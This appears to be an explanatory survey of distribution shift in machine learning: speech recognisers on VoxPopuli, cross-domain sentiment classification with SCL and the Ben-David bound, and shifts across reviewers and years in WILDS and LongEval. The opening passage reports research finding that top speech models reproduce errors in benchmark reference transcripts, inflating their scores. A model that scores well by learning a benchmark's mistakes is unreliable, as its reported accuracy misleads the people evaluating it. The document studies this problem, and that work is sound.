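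The six models with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the official transcripts. The other five, all at 6.5% or above, reproduced at most 10%, and Whisper about 2%. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) describes a clip in which the speaker says "one thousand six hundred amendments" but the official transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Several models also wrote "1" or "one".

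A model's measured word error rate (WER) falls each time it reproduces an error in the reference transcript. With errors in 3% of the reference words, a model that reproduces 30% of them scores about 0.9 points lower than one that reproduces none. The gap between the worst of the six leaders and the best of the other five is about 0.7 points, so reproduced errors could account for much of the leaders' advantage.

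The team then collected European Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. The transcripts had errors of the same kinds, and the share that each model reproduced changed as follows:

| Model | VoxPopuli | June 2026 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 15% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 19% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 13% |
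| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 7% |

The gap between Cohere's model and Whisper in the rate of copied mistakes shrank from 28 points to 5. The rates for Whisper and Voxtral rose, possibly because the new recordings contain different errors, some of which may be easier to make by accident. Phi-4's rate did not drop. These rates don't measure how much the models' overall word error rate (WER) would rise on new speeches.

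An experiment on the old recordings gives clearer evidence of what triggers the copying. Appending eight seconds of ordinary conversation to each VoxPopuli clip cut Cohere's copying rate from 30% to 6% and Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 5%. Appending another VoxPopuli clip made no difference. The target words were the same in both cases, so the sound of the surrounding recording affected whether these models produced what the speaker said or what the benchmark's transcript would contain. The rate for IBM's Granite, however, stayed at about 20%.

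Nobody knows how the models came to copy the dataset's errors. In the widely used public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the affected models copied slightly fewer errors for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Lebryk and colleagues mention leaked data, memorisation and choosing models by their benchmark scores as possible causes. They advise against splitting recordings at random into training and test sets. A random split satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, so a model can score higher by learning the collection's mistakes.

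### Breadth, amount or architecture

Whisper differed from wav2vec 2.0 in the variety and amount of its training data and in its network design. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits scale and diversity together. Other experiments by Radford and colleagues partly separate these explanations.

Neither architecture nor size can be the whole explanation. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters, a fortieth as many as the largest, and still matches the best LibriSpeech models on other datasets. However, Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's decoder, which also works as a language model, helps make it robust. They compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had no language model, and they didn't test Whisper without its decoder.

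To measure the effect of amount, they trained the same medium-sized network on random fractions of the data:

| Hours of training data | Average WER on 12 English datasets |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

Variety in the training data evidently achieves little without quantity. The smallest sample came from the same varied sources as the full dataset and contained about 2,200 hours of English, more than twice as much transcribed speech as LibriSpeech. Yet the model trained on it had an average WER of 30.5%, no better than wav2vec 2.0's 29.3%. (The two averages cover slightly different datasets, and web transcripts are less accurate than LibriSpeech's.) In English, the benefit of more data fell off sharply beyond about 14,000 hours, and a further 50-fold increase lowered the WER by only 4.5 points.

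Across languages, the amount of training data predicted accuracy well, with word error rate roughly halving for every 16-fold increase in hours. But a language with 10,000 hours of web audio probably also has more kinds of speakers and settings than one with 100, so this trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the amount of data and how much from its variety.

Other evidence supports training on broad data. Radford and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which recognisers trained on several datasets did better on new ones than recognisers trained on a single source. Piratla reasons that with many kinds of training data, a new kind is likely to be closer to at least one of them. Training on narrower data can also make a recogniser less robust, even if its architecture stays the same. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on one collection of interviews, its WER on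 a documentary film nearly tripled.

A broadly trained speech recogniser can still make more errors than one trained on more speech like the test data. On the multilingual version of VoxPopuli, Whisper's average WER was 13.6%, compared with 8.1% for the best rival, and Radford and colleagues suspect that the rivals had trained on much more speech of that kind. Covering more languages can also raise the error rate. When NVIDIA extended its Canary model from 4 languages to 25, the model's average WER on short English clips rose from 6.50% to 7.15%. Radford and colleagues found that small multilingual models also did worse in English than models trained on English alone, but their largest multilingual models did slightly better.

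None of these comparisons varies the kind of training data while holding the amount fixed. A direct test would train two identical networks, one on 10,000 hours of audiobooks and the other on 10,000 hours of mixed recordings with equally accurate transcripts. Comparing finished products is a poor substitute. Lebryk and colleagues note that most of the models that reproduced VoxPopuli's errors had been trained on less than a million hours, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which rarely reproduced them, had been trained on 40 million. The larger dataset may have helped because it was more varied, or because benchmark recordings made up a smaller share of it.

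## Sentiment classifiers moved from one product type to another

Shifts are easier to inspect in text than in sound, because anyone can list the words that appear only in the new data. A company that has labelled thousands of book reviews may want to sort reviews of kitchen goods by sentiment without labelling those too. In a standard test, simple classifiers trained on reviews of one product type got about 27% of reviews of another type wrong, and they did worst when the two types were very different.

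### New words and new meanings

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) quotes four Amazon customer reviews. One reader calls a novel's dialogue "completely believable" and its plot "totally heartwrenching", while another complains of "pedestrian writing" and "hackneyed character development". In the reviews of kitchen and household goods, one buyer is returning a deep fryer "due to a defective lid closure", and another is delighted with a device for quietening dogs because "all barking and fighting has ceased".

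Most words that signal sentiment are used mainly for one product type. Reviewers rarely call a lid "hackneyed" or a novel "defective," though either word would still be a complaint. When a classifier trained on book reviews is given its first review containing "defective," this is therefore covariate shift, since the input is unfamiliar but the word's relationship to the correct label has not changed. Importance weighting helps little, because it only reweights the training reviews, and none of them mention defective lids.

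"Heartwrenching" raises a different problem. The same reader praises the novel highly by saying that only someone made of stone could have finished it without tears. In a review of a deep fryer, tears would more likely mean a burn, so the same word would indicate the opposite verdict, as in concept shift.

As with the dishwasher and loudspeaker reviews, the kind of shift depends on the input. If the input is the whole review, this is covariate shift, because the text usually reveals the product. But most classifiers of the 2000s gave each word, or each pair of neighbouring words, one fixed weight, and classified a review as positive if the weights added up to more than zero. Such a model cannot give "tears" a positive weight for novels and a negative one for fryers, so for a single word the change in meaning acts as concept shift.

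### Twelve transfers between four product types

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced the standard test, which uses Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Each product type has 1,000 positive reviews (four or five stars), 1,000 negative reviews (one or two stars) and thousands of unlabelled reviews. Training on one type and testing on another gives 12 combinations.

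Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, reran all 12 with a classifier that weights single words and word pairs. They trained it on 1,600 reviews of one type and tested it on all 2,000 labelled reviews of another. Without any adaptation, its accuracy was:

| Trained on | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 76.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
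| DVDs | 73.6% | – | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Electronics | 67.9% | 69.2% | – | 82.4% |
| Kitchen | 67.7% | 70.2% | 81.6% | – |

Transfer works worst from kitchen goods to books and best from electronics to kitchen goods. Books and DVDs both tell stories, while electronics and kitchen goods are both appliances that can break. Accuracy averages 78.4% for transfers within these two pairs and 70.4% for the eight transfers between them.

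Ziser and Reichart did not report accuracy for classifiers trained and tested on the same product type, so some of the differences may come from the difficulty of the reviews. Book reviews, for example, might be hard to classify even for a classifier trained on them. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because the test reviews are identical. On electronics, training on kitchen goods instead of books raises accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, so at least that much of the books classifier's error on electronics comes from training on book reviews.

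### Structural correspondence learning

Blitzer and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with structural correspondence learning (SCL), a method first developed for labelling parts of speech. SCL needs labelled reviews of the old product type, but only unlabelled reviews of the new one. It assumes that a developer can work out what "defective" means from the words that appear alongside it.

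The method starts by choosing pivots, which Blitzer defined as "features which behave in the same way for discriminative learning in both domains" (quoted in *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2019). "Excellent" and "disappointed" are good candidates. The program finds words and word pairs that are frequent in both product types, then keeps those with the highest mutual information with the old type's labels, meaning those whose presence best predicts whether a review is positive. Ziser and Reichart used 1,000 pivots in their rerun.

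Next, the program trains one predictor per pivot. Each predictor sees only the other words in a review and guesses whether its pivot also appears there. This requires no human labels, because the program can check the answer in the text, so it can train on unlabelled reviews of both types. Suppose that two of the predictors learn these weights:

| Word | Predicting "excellent" | Predicting "disappointed" |
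|---|---|---|
| believable (books) | +1 | −1 |
| hackneyed (books) | −1 | +1 |
| dishwasher-safe (kitchen) | +1 | −1 |
| defective (kitchen) | −1 | +1 |

The third step uses singular value decomposition to condense the weights of all the predictors into shared features, typically 50 to 150. This method finds the patterns that account for most of a table of numbers. One pattern is enough in this example, because the second column is the first with its signs reversed. The shared feature adds 1 for "believable" or "dishwasher-safe" and subtracts 1 for "hackneyed" or "defective".

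Finally, the program adds the shared features to each review's original word counts and trains the sentiment classifier on the labelled book reviews. The classifier learns that reviews with a negative score on the shared feature are usually complaints. A kitchen review containing "defective" also gets a negative score, so the classifier can recognise it as a complaint even though none of the labelled training reviews contained that word.

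SCL therefore helps with unfamiliar words, but much less with words that change their meaning. If "tears" accompanies "excellent" in book reviews and "disappointed" in kitchen reviews, the predictors' weights for "tears" will tend to cancel out. But the classifier also uses the original word counts, and it has learned from the labelled book reviews that "tears" is a good sign. A pivot that changes its meaning would do more damage, and SCL would not detect the change because it checks pivots only against labels from the original product type.

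### How much of the loss SCL recovered

Blitzer and colleagues measured the loss from adaptation as the extra error compared with a classifier trained on the right product type. SCL reduced this loss by 46% on average. For example, if a classifier trained on kitchen reviews were 86% accurate on them and one trained on book reviews were 76% accurate, a 46% reduction would recover 4.6 of the 10 points. The loss was 30% smaller than with the original version of SCL, which did not use the labels to choose pivots. These percentages imply that the original version reduced the loss by only about 23%.

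The gain was much smaller in the 2016 rerun:

| Transfer | No adaptation | SCL | Neural SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to books | 67.7% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| DVDs to books | 73.6% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| DVDs to electronics | 70.9% | 71.5% | 78.1% |
| Electronics to kitchen | 82.4% | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.1% | 74.3% | 78.1% |

SCL recovered at most a quarter of the loss here, well below 46%, if a classifier trained on the right product type would do at least as well as the best of the three transferred ones. On that assumption, the average loss was at least 5.3 points, and SCL gained about 1.3 points (before rounding).

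The two experiments differed in at least two ways that could explain the discrepancy. In 2007 the unlabelled reviews were half positive and half negative, whereas the 2016 set was mostly positive, with average ratings of about four stars out of five. Ziser and Reichart chose the 2016 set because real collections of unlabelled reviews are rarely balanced, but a set with few complaints contains fewer examples of the words that accompany "disappointed". The 2007 team also tested on only 400 reviews of each type. Hoeffding's margin for that many reviews is almost 7 points, so the 2007 results for individual pairs were imprecise.

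Ziser and Reichart's method, neural SCL, replaces the separate predictors with a small neural network that predicts all the pivots at once from a shared hidden layer. The best version also uses word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, so that "great" and "excellent" count as nearly the same pivot. The network's advantage was larger on sentences from blogs. Classifiers trained on product reviews averaged 65.2% accuracy on these sentences without adaptation and 76.9% with neural SCL. Always answering "positive" would have scored 56%.

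### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David and colleagues asked when a classifier trained on one distribution can be expected to work on another. For any classifier f from a chosen family, such as all those that give each word one weight, they proved that

deployment risk(f) ≤ training risk(f) + ½ × divergence + λ.

A held-out test estimates the training risk. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ for classifiers in the family. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of book reviews and some fraction of kitchen reviews. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. It can be estimated from unlabelled reviews, because measuring how often two classifiers disagree doesn't require the correct labels.

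The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that a single classifier in the family can achieve on the two distributions together:

λ = minimum over g of [training risk(g) + deployment risk(g)].

λ is small when one set of word weights works well for both books and kitchen goods, and large when many words change meaning between them, because no single set of weights can then suit both.

Suppose that f errs on 15% of book reviews. The best joint classifier, g, errs on 8% of book reviews and 10% of kitchen reviews, so λ is 18%. No two classifiers in the family have disagreement rates that differ by more than 12 percentage points between the two types. The proof then takes three steps:

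- When f and g disagree on a book review, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree on at most 15% + 8% = 23% of book reviews.
- Their disagreement rate can be at most 12 points higher on kitchen reviews, which makes 35%.
- When f is wrong about a kitchen review, either g is also wrong or the two disagree, so f errs on at most 35% + 10% = 45% of kitchen reviews.

The formula gives the same total, 15% + 12% + 18% = 45%.

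### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, but there is a practical approximation. The developer labels each book review 0 and each kitchen review 1, ignores sentiment, and trains a classifier to tell the two types apart. If there are equally many reviews of each type and the classifier's error is e, the estimated divergence is

2 × (1 − 2e).

Researchers call this the proxy A-distance. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e is 50%), 1.6 when e is 10%, and 2, the maximum, when the classifier makes no errors.

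Ben-David and colleagues found that the distance between two product types correlated well with the error of a classifier trained on one and tested on the other. Classifiers tested on clothing reviews made more errors when they were trained on more distant product types. A developer who can label reviews for only one product type could use the distance to choose which one.

A later measure based on unlabelled text failed to predict the loss in accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) compared which words influence a model's classifications in the old and new texts. The correlation between changes in these influences and the loss was 0.21 for one version of the measure and 0.007 for another.

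### Why the bound is loose

The 45% in the example depends on an unrealistically small distance. Half the distance is 12 points only if a classifier confuses book reviews with kitchen reviews 44% of the time, but words like "novel" and "lid" make most of them easy to tell apart. If the classifier confused them 10% of the time, half the distance would be 80 points and the bound would rise to 15% + 80% + 18% = 113%, which guarantees nothing. In Ben-David and colleagues' approximation for clothing reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half when the training reviews were about books or DVDs.

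The bound has to cover the worst case, in which f relies on exactly the words that distinguish the two product types, whereas a good sentiment classifier gives little weight to words like "novel" and "lid". The proof also adds up errors that may overlap, since f and g often misclassify the same reviews.

Estimating the divergence from a sample makes the guarantee weaker still. The full theorem includes a correction for this, which for m unlabelled reviews of each type is

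4 × √((2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m).

δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For the team's classifiers, which used 1,600 words and word pairs, d was 1,601. With 5,000 reviews of each type and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 400 million reviews of each type. The team said it had far too little data for meaningful numerical guarantees, and instead used the theory to predict how errors would vary.

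The proxy A-distance also tends to underestimate the divergence in the theorem. It comes from a single trained classifier that may not be the best in its family, and even the best one gives only a lower limit. A bound calculated from this estimate could therefore fall below the true bound, so it would not be guaranteed to hold.

### Why λ stays unknown

λ includes an error on the deployment distribution, and measuring that requires correct answers for reviews of the new type. As with the flipped labels for cats and dogs, unlabelled data would not reveal that "tears" had turned from praise into complaint.

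Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible for product reviews. They reasoned that one good classifier for all products probably exists, because most positive words are positive for every product. This judgement about language is plausible for "excellent", but their unlabelled data could not confirm it.

A developer with enough labelled kitchen reviews to estimate λ would hardly need the bound, because 400 of them would be enough to measure the book classifier's error on kitchen goods directly, to within about 7 percentage points. The labelled reviews are also useful for training. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight to give reviews of the old and new types when a developer has labels for both. With settings close to those of their experiments, their theory gave the old type no weight once there were about 3,130 labelled reviews of the new one, however many old reviews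 were available. The weights calculated from the theory also gave low error in their tests.

### Making the product types look alike

The bound suggested that if features made reviews of books and kitchen goods look the same but kept praise distinct from complaint, both the divergence and the training risk would be small. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already argued that a good representation is crucial in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which presented an earlier version of the theory, and they used the features from SCL to test it.

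Domain-adversarial training pursues this aim directly. A neural network converts each review into features, from which one classifier predicts the sentiment and another predicts the product type. Training adjusts the network to help the first and hinder the second, roughly by minimising

sentiment error on labelled reviews − μ × error in telling the types apart,

where μ sets the balance between the two aims. In Ziser and Reichart's comparison, a version of this method averaged 76.1% over the 12 transfers, better than SCL but worse than neural SCL.

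Removing the differences between product types can also remove useful information. In an extreme case, the network could give praise for books the same features as complaints about kitchen goods, and complaints about books the same features as praise for kitchen goods. The product types would be indistinguishable, but a classifier that labelled every book review correctly would label every kitchen review incorrectly. λ would then be at its maximum of 100%, but the training objective would not reflect this.

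### Pretrained models

Language models pretrained on huge amounts of general text need such methods less. They have already processed "defective" in many contexts before they are trained on labelled book reviews. They also represent each word according to its surroundings, so "tears" can have different features in a sentence about a novel and in one about a fryer. Much of the apparent concept shift in a classifier with one weight per word may therefore disappear. At first, researchers combined pretraining with the older ideas. *PERL* (Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart, 2020) trained BERT further to predict pivots and did better than strong rival methods across 22 sentiment transfers.

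More recent evidence suggests that a good pretrained model can make adaptation unnecessary for similar kinds of review. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) used three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network on its output to classify restaurant and product reviews. The full system, which included adaptation methods, was 92.9% to 95.0% accurate on Amazon reviews and 89.3% to 91.3% on sentences from film reviews, about 4 points lower. Removing the adaptation methods or combining them differently barely changed the results on films.

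Some of the 4-point gap may come from length rather than subject. The film sentences average 20 words and the Amazon reviews 76, so the classifier has less text to work with in the film sentences. But the film sentences also come from a well-known public benchmark that the pretrained model may have seen before, which would make the gap look too small. The model may also have seen the 2007 Amazon reviews, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, a 2025 work, still uses to test classifiers on product types left out of their training.

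Financial news was much harder. Without adaptation, the smallest Qwen model had an F1 score of 0.309. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Labeling every item positive would have scored 0.38. Combining two adaptation methods, one of them adversarial training, raised the model's score to 0.637. But adversarial training lowered the score of FinBERT, a model pretrained on financial text, from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues suggest that adaptation helps when a model has learned little about the new subject but can erase useful knowledge when it has learned a lot. This conclusion is tentative because the test had only 93 items and the largest Qwen model's scores varied considerably between training runs.

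### From reviews to tweets

Harkare and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on film reviews, Amazon reviews, hotel reviews and tweets, with 10,000 training texts of each kind. They measured how far the F1 score on a new kind of text differed from the score on the old kind. The last column covers six variants of methods designed to reduce this gap:

| New kind of text | BERT | RoBERTa | Methods to reduce the gap |
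|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.013–0.024 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.019–0.034 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.017–0.032 |
| Tweets | 0.240 | 0.271 | 0.238–0.264 |

The table may overstate the benefit of the special methods. Each of them trained on all three other kinds of text, whereas the plain models trained on one kind at a time, and the plain models' averages for reviews include models trained only on tweets. Greater variety in the training data might account for most of the improvement. One of the team's experiments supports this explanation. Their own method penalises a model for relying heavily on a few words, and when they picked those words at random, the gaps for the three kinds of review stayed between 0.016 and 0.033.

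Neither the extra sources nor the special methods made much difference on tweets. The team's method reached an F1 score of about 0.71 on them, compared with about 0.95 on the reviews it had trained on. Tweets differ from reviews in length, slang and subject, and some may be too short for anyone to judge, so it isn't clear how much of the gap better training could remove. The platform and the writers also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of product type alone.

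*Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also found that varied training data helps. Classifiers trained on one kind of Marathi text lost accuracy on other kinds, while training on three kinds gave steadier results. Unlabelled text is still useful where pretrained models are weaker. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026) trained open language models for a single pass on about 202,000 unlabelled Romanian and Italian reviews of books, films and music. All the models improved, one by 5.7 points of F1 in Romanian, but the best score in Italian was still only 62.9%.

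### Asking a language model directly

A developer can now classify reviews with a large language model without first training it on labelled examples. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by sending each model product reviews with an instruction to answer in one word, "positive" or "negative". Such a model has no single source product type, so the usual measure of loss does not apply. The developer can only test it on labelled reviews of each product type and compare the results.

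A prompted language model's advantage over a trained classifier also depends on the choice of labels. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) compared several language models with fine-tuned versions of a Turkish BERT on reviews from online shops. When the labels were positive, neutral and negative, the fine-tuned models beat every prompted one. The prompted models tended to label neutral reviews as positive or negative, and several were much more competitive when the neutral class was left out. This may be because the border between "neutral" and "mildly positive" is partly a convention of each dataset. A fine-tuned model learns that convention from labelled examples, which a model given only an instruction doesn't have.

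## Sentiment classifiers facing new reviewers and later years

A shop that trains a classifier on its own reviews avoids the shift between product types, but it will still get reviews from new customers, and customers' language changes over the years. In one large test on Amazon reviews, accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower for new reviewers than for those in the training data, and it differed far more between individual reviewers. Losses over time ranged from almost nothing for book reviews to more than 10% over five years for tweets about gender equality.

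### Accuracy for the worst-served reviewers

In the Amazon task of the WILDS benchmark, a model reads a review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. Predicting four stars for a five-star review counts as an error, so accuracy is much lower than for a classifier that only separates praise from complaint. Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. They tested it on 75 other reviews from each of 626 of those people, and 75 from each of 1,334 people not in the training data.

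They scored the model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so its accuracy is that low or lower for a tenth of reviewers. The lowest accuracy for any reviewer would be a poor measure because, with so many people and only 75 reviews each, it depends heavily on luck.

| Test reviewers | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 74.7% | 57.3% |
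| New | 71.9% | 53.8% |

For about 130 of the new reviewers, the model got at least 46% of the ratings wrong. Its accuracy for individuals ranged from 12% to 100%. The average barely reflects the reviewers with the worst results, since a further 20-point drop in accuracy for the lowest tenth would lower it by only 2 points.

Chance explains some of the spread between reviewers. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everyone, its measured accuracy on 75 reviews would still be only 65.4% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. But chance accounts for less of the gap than this figure suggests, because the squares of the standard deviations add, not the standard deviations themselves. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 14 points, while chance alone would produce one of about 5. That leaves a standard deviation of √(14² − 5²), or about 13 points, for real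 variation between reviewers, and puts the true 10th percentile at about 55%.

Reviewers on Yelp, a site for rating restaurants and other businesses, differ from one another less than Amazon's do, although the two 10th percentiles are close. The average score on Yelp is 71.5% and the 10th percentile is 56.0%, but each person in that test supplied only 25 reviews, and the same calculation gives a real spread of about 8 points.

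A sentiment classifier loses relatively little accuracy on Amazon reviewers who are new to it. Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers at random to the new and previously seen groups, so the 2.8-point drop in average accuracy should come from the reviewers being new. A second pair of test sets gave a drop of 3.0 points. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is much larger, at 18.1 points for new reviewers and 17.4 points for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data.

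### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all reviews, so it can neglect a group that contributes few of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, chooses the model that minimises

max(risk on group 1, risk on group 2, …, risk on group K).

The training program gives each group a weight, raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss, and minimizes the weighted total loss. Unlike importance weighting, this needs no data from deployment, because the average risk over any mix of the same groups can't exceed the worst group's risk.

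Group DRO lowers the loss for the worst-served group, but it can raise the average loss. Suppose a model must give one rating to the sentence "fine, but a bit slow", and its loss is the squared error in stars. People who write 90% of the reviews mean four stars by it, and people who write the other 10% mean two. Ordinary training gives a rating of 3.8 stars, with a loss of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Group DRO gives 3 stars, with a loss of 1 for both. The worst loss falls by more than two thirds, but the average loss rises from 0.36 to 1.

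Group DRO worked well on another WILDS task, in which a model flags abusive online comments and the groups are comments that mention particular demographic groups. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the Amazon reviews, neither group DRO nor any of the other methods beat ordinary training:

| Training method | Familiar, average | Familiar, 10th percentile | New, average | New, 10th percentile |
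|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 57.3% | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| CORAL | 73.4% | 55.1% | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| IRM | 72.9% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| Equal weight for each star rating | 70.7% | 54.4% | 68.6% | 52.0% |

CORAL (correlation alignment) pushes the network towards features whose averages and correlations are the same for every group. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) seeks features for which the same linear classifier is best for every group.

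For new reviewers, the half-point difference between ordinary training and group DRO at the 10th percentile is smaller than the variation between training runs. On average, group DRO scored 1.9 points lower, which is more than that variation. It fails partly because new reviewers are not among the groups whose loss it minimises, but there must be another reason, since it also did worse for familiar reviewers. Perhaps the reviewers with the highest losses are unpredictable, so giving them more weight teaches the model little that applies to others.

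### Wording, star habits and noise

A reviewer's ratings can be hard to predict because the wording is unfamiliar. If nobody in the training data used "slaps" as praise, the model may misread a review that does. This is covariate shift, and training on reviews from more people can fix it.

Reviewers also use star ratings differently. Two people may both write "Works as described", but one gives five stars because the product works, and the other gives three because they reserve five for exceptional products. The correct rating for the same text depends on who wrote it, so this is concept shift unless the model's input includes information about the reviewer, which other people's reviews can't supply.

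Some ratings can't be predicted from the review's text. A review that reads "Bought this for my sister" doesn't indicate a rating, and people sometimes click the wrong star. Koh and colleagues mention that some reviewers may not write text that is informative about their ratings. In these cases, a model with access to a reviewer's past ratings can still guess that person's usual rating.

Unfamiliar wording is the only one of these problems that a developer can fix without learning something about the individual. If the model predicts a customer's ratings badly, the developer can try to identify the problem from some of that customer's rated reviews. Suppose the model is right on 15 of a person's 75 reviews and predicts one star too many on the other 60. The person is a strict marker, and subtracting a star from every prediction raises accuracy from 20% to 80%. If instead 30 predictions are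 too high and 30 too low, no fixed correction gets more than 30 reviews right. The developer could then ask other people to guess the ratings from the text. If they succeed where the model fails, the problem is probably the wording. If they fail too, the text may not contain enough information to predict the rating.

The WILDS results don't settle how much each cause contributes. Koh and colleagues had too few reviews per person to train a model on the worst-served reviewers alone, which would have shown whether those people's ratings are predictable at all. Weighting the star ratings equally failed, which suggests that an overall imbalance between ratings is not the main problem. However, this weighting does not correct for one person's tendency to give mostly threes.

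The 3-point advantage of familiar reviewers is also weak evidence of how well a personalised model could perform, because each of these reviewers supplied less than 0.1% of the training reviews on average and the model did not receive their names. Koh and colleagues suggest methods that make predictions specific to each user.

### Old labels and later reviews

To measure the effect of time, Koh and colleagues trained BERT on a million Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Its accuracy was 76.0% on the later reviews and 75.0% on the reviews it had trained on. These two figures alone do not show that the model improved over time.

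The later reviews were easier to classify. The team trained a second model on reviews from 2014 to 2018 and tested both models on the same later reviews. The second was more accurate in every year. The largest difference was 1.1 points, for 2018, five years after the first model's newest training review. The first model therefore lost about 0.2 points a year, all of which retraining restored. On Yelp, a model trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 lost at most 3.1 points, also for 2018, or about 0.6 points a year. Shops can easily check for such losses because customers who write new reviews also supply the ratings.

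Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained classifiers on a single year of text and tested them on every other year in the collection, earlier and later. They used three collections:

- Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018, with either one star or five.
- Tweets on any subject from 2013 to 2020, which the collection's creators had labelled positive or negative by their emojis.
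- Tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, labelled by hashtag as supporting or opposing it.

On later book reviews, the classifiers did about as well as on reviews from their training year, and sometimes slightly better. They did slightly worse on later general tweets. On the tweets about gender equality, even the best language model, BERT, lost more than 10% of its F1 score over five years. The team kept the number of texts and the balance of labels the same in every year, so these losses do not include the effects of label shift, which a real shop would also face if its customers grew more critical.

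Vocabulary explains part of the contrast. The range of words in the book reviews narrowed over the years, so most of the words in late reviews had already appeared in the early ones used for training. Scores fell when the team trained a classifier on late reviews and tested it on early ones. In both collections of tweets, about 60% of the words in a year's vocabulary appeared in no other year.

Alkhalifa and colleagues therefore proposed a familiarity score that needs no labels:

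familiarity = words in both vocabularies / words only in the new text.

If 6,000 of the different words in the new text appeared in the training text and 2,000 did not, the score is 6,000 / 2,000 = 3. The correlation between this score and the best classifier's performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three collections. The score therefore accounts for a quarter to a third of the variation in performance, so a developer can use it as a warning but still needs a labelled test.

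### LongEval's tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021

LongEval is a series of public competitions on how well systems keep working as their data age. Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab*, describe its first sentiment task. Teams received 49,608 tweets from 2014 to 2016 with labels inferred from emojis, which the organisers had deleted from the text. The final tests used 908 tweets each from 2016, 2018 and 2021. The organisers measured the effect of age by

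relative drop = (F1 on later tweets − F1 on 2016 tweets) / F1 on 2016 tweets.

In a practice round, two teams and the organisers' baseline had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.82 on tweets from 2016, and lost 2.5 to 2.7 points on tweets from 2018. That is about 1.3 points a year, more than twice the yearly loss on Yelp.

*Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023) describes the system that placed second in the final round. The system put the date in front of each tweet so that the model could learn that a phrase had different meanings in 2014 and 2016. Recording the date can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, just as recording the type of product can. There were still no labelled tweets from after 2016 to train on, so Ninalga used the model to label unlabelled tweets and trained a second model on the results.

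The system had the smallest relative drop of any entry on the 2018 tweets, at 6.6%. With 908 tweets per test, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points between two years, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

Its overall F1 score was only 0.69, whereas even the practice baseline had averaged 0.77. Part of the difference may come from the 2021 tweets, which the practice round did not include, but the labels had also changed. The practice tweets had emoji labels like the training data, while people labelled the tweets in the final round. Five people labelled each tweet. All five agreed on only 8.5% of the tweets, and at most three agreed on more than two thirds. A classifier can't match such labels consistently, however recent its training data. The comparison between years is still fair because the organisers obtained the labels for all three years in the same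 way.

### Emoticon labels and human labels

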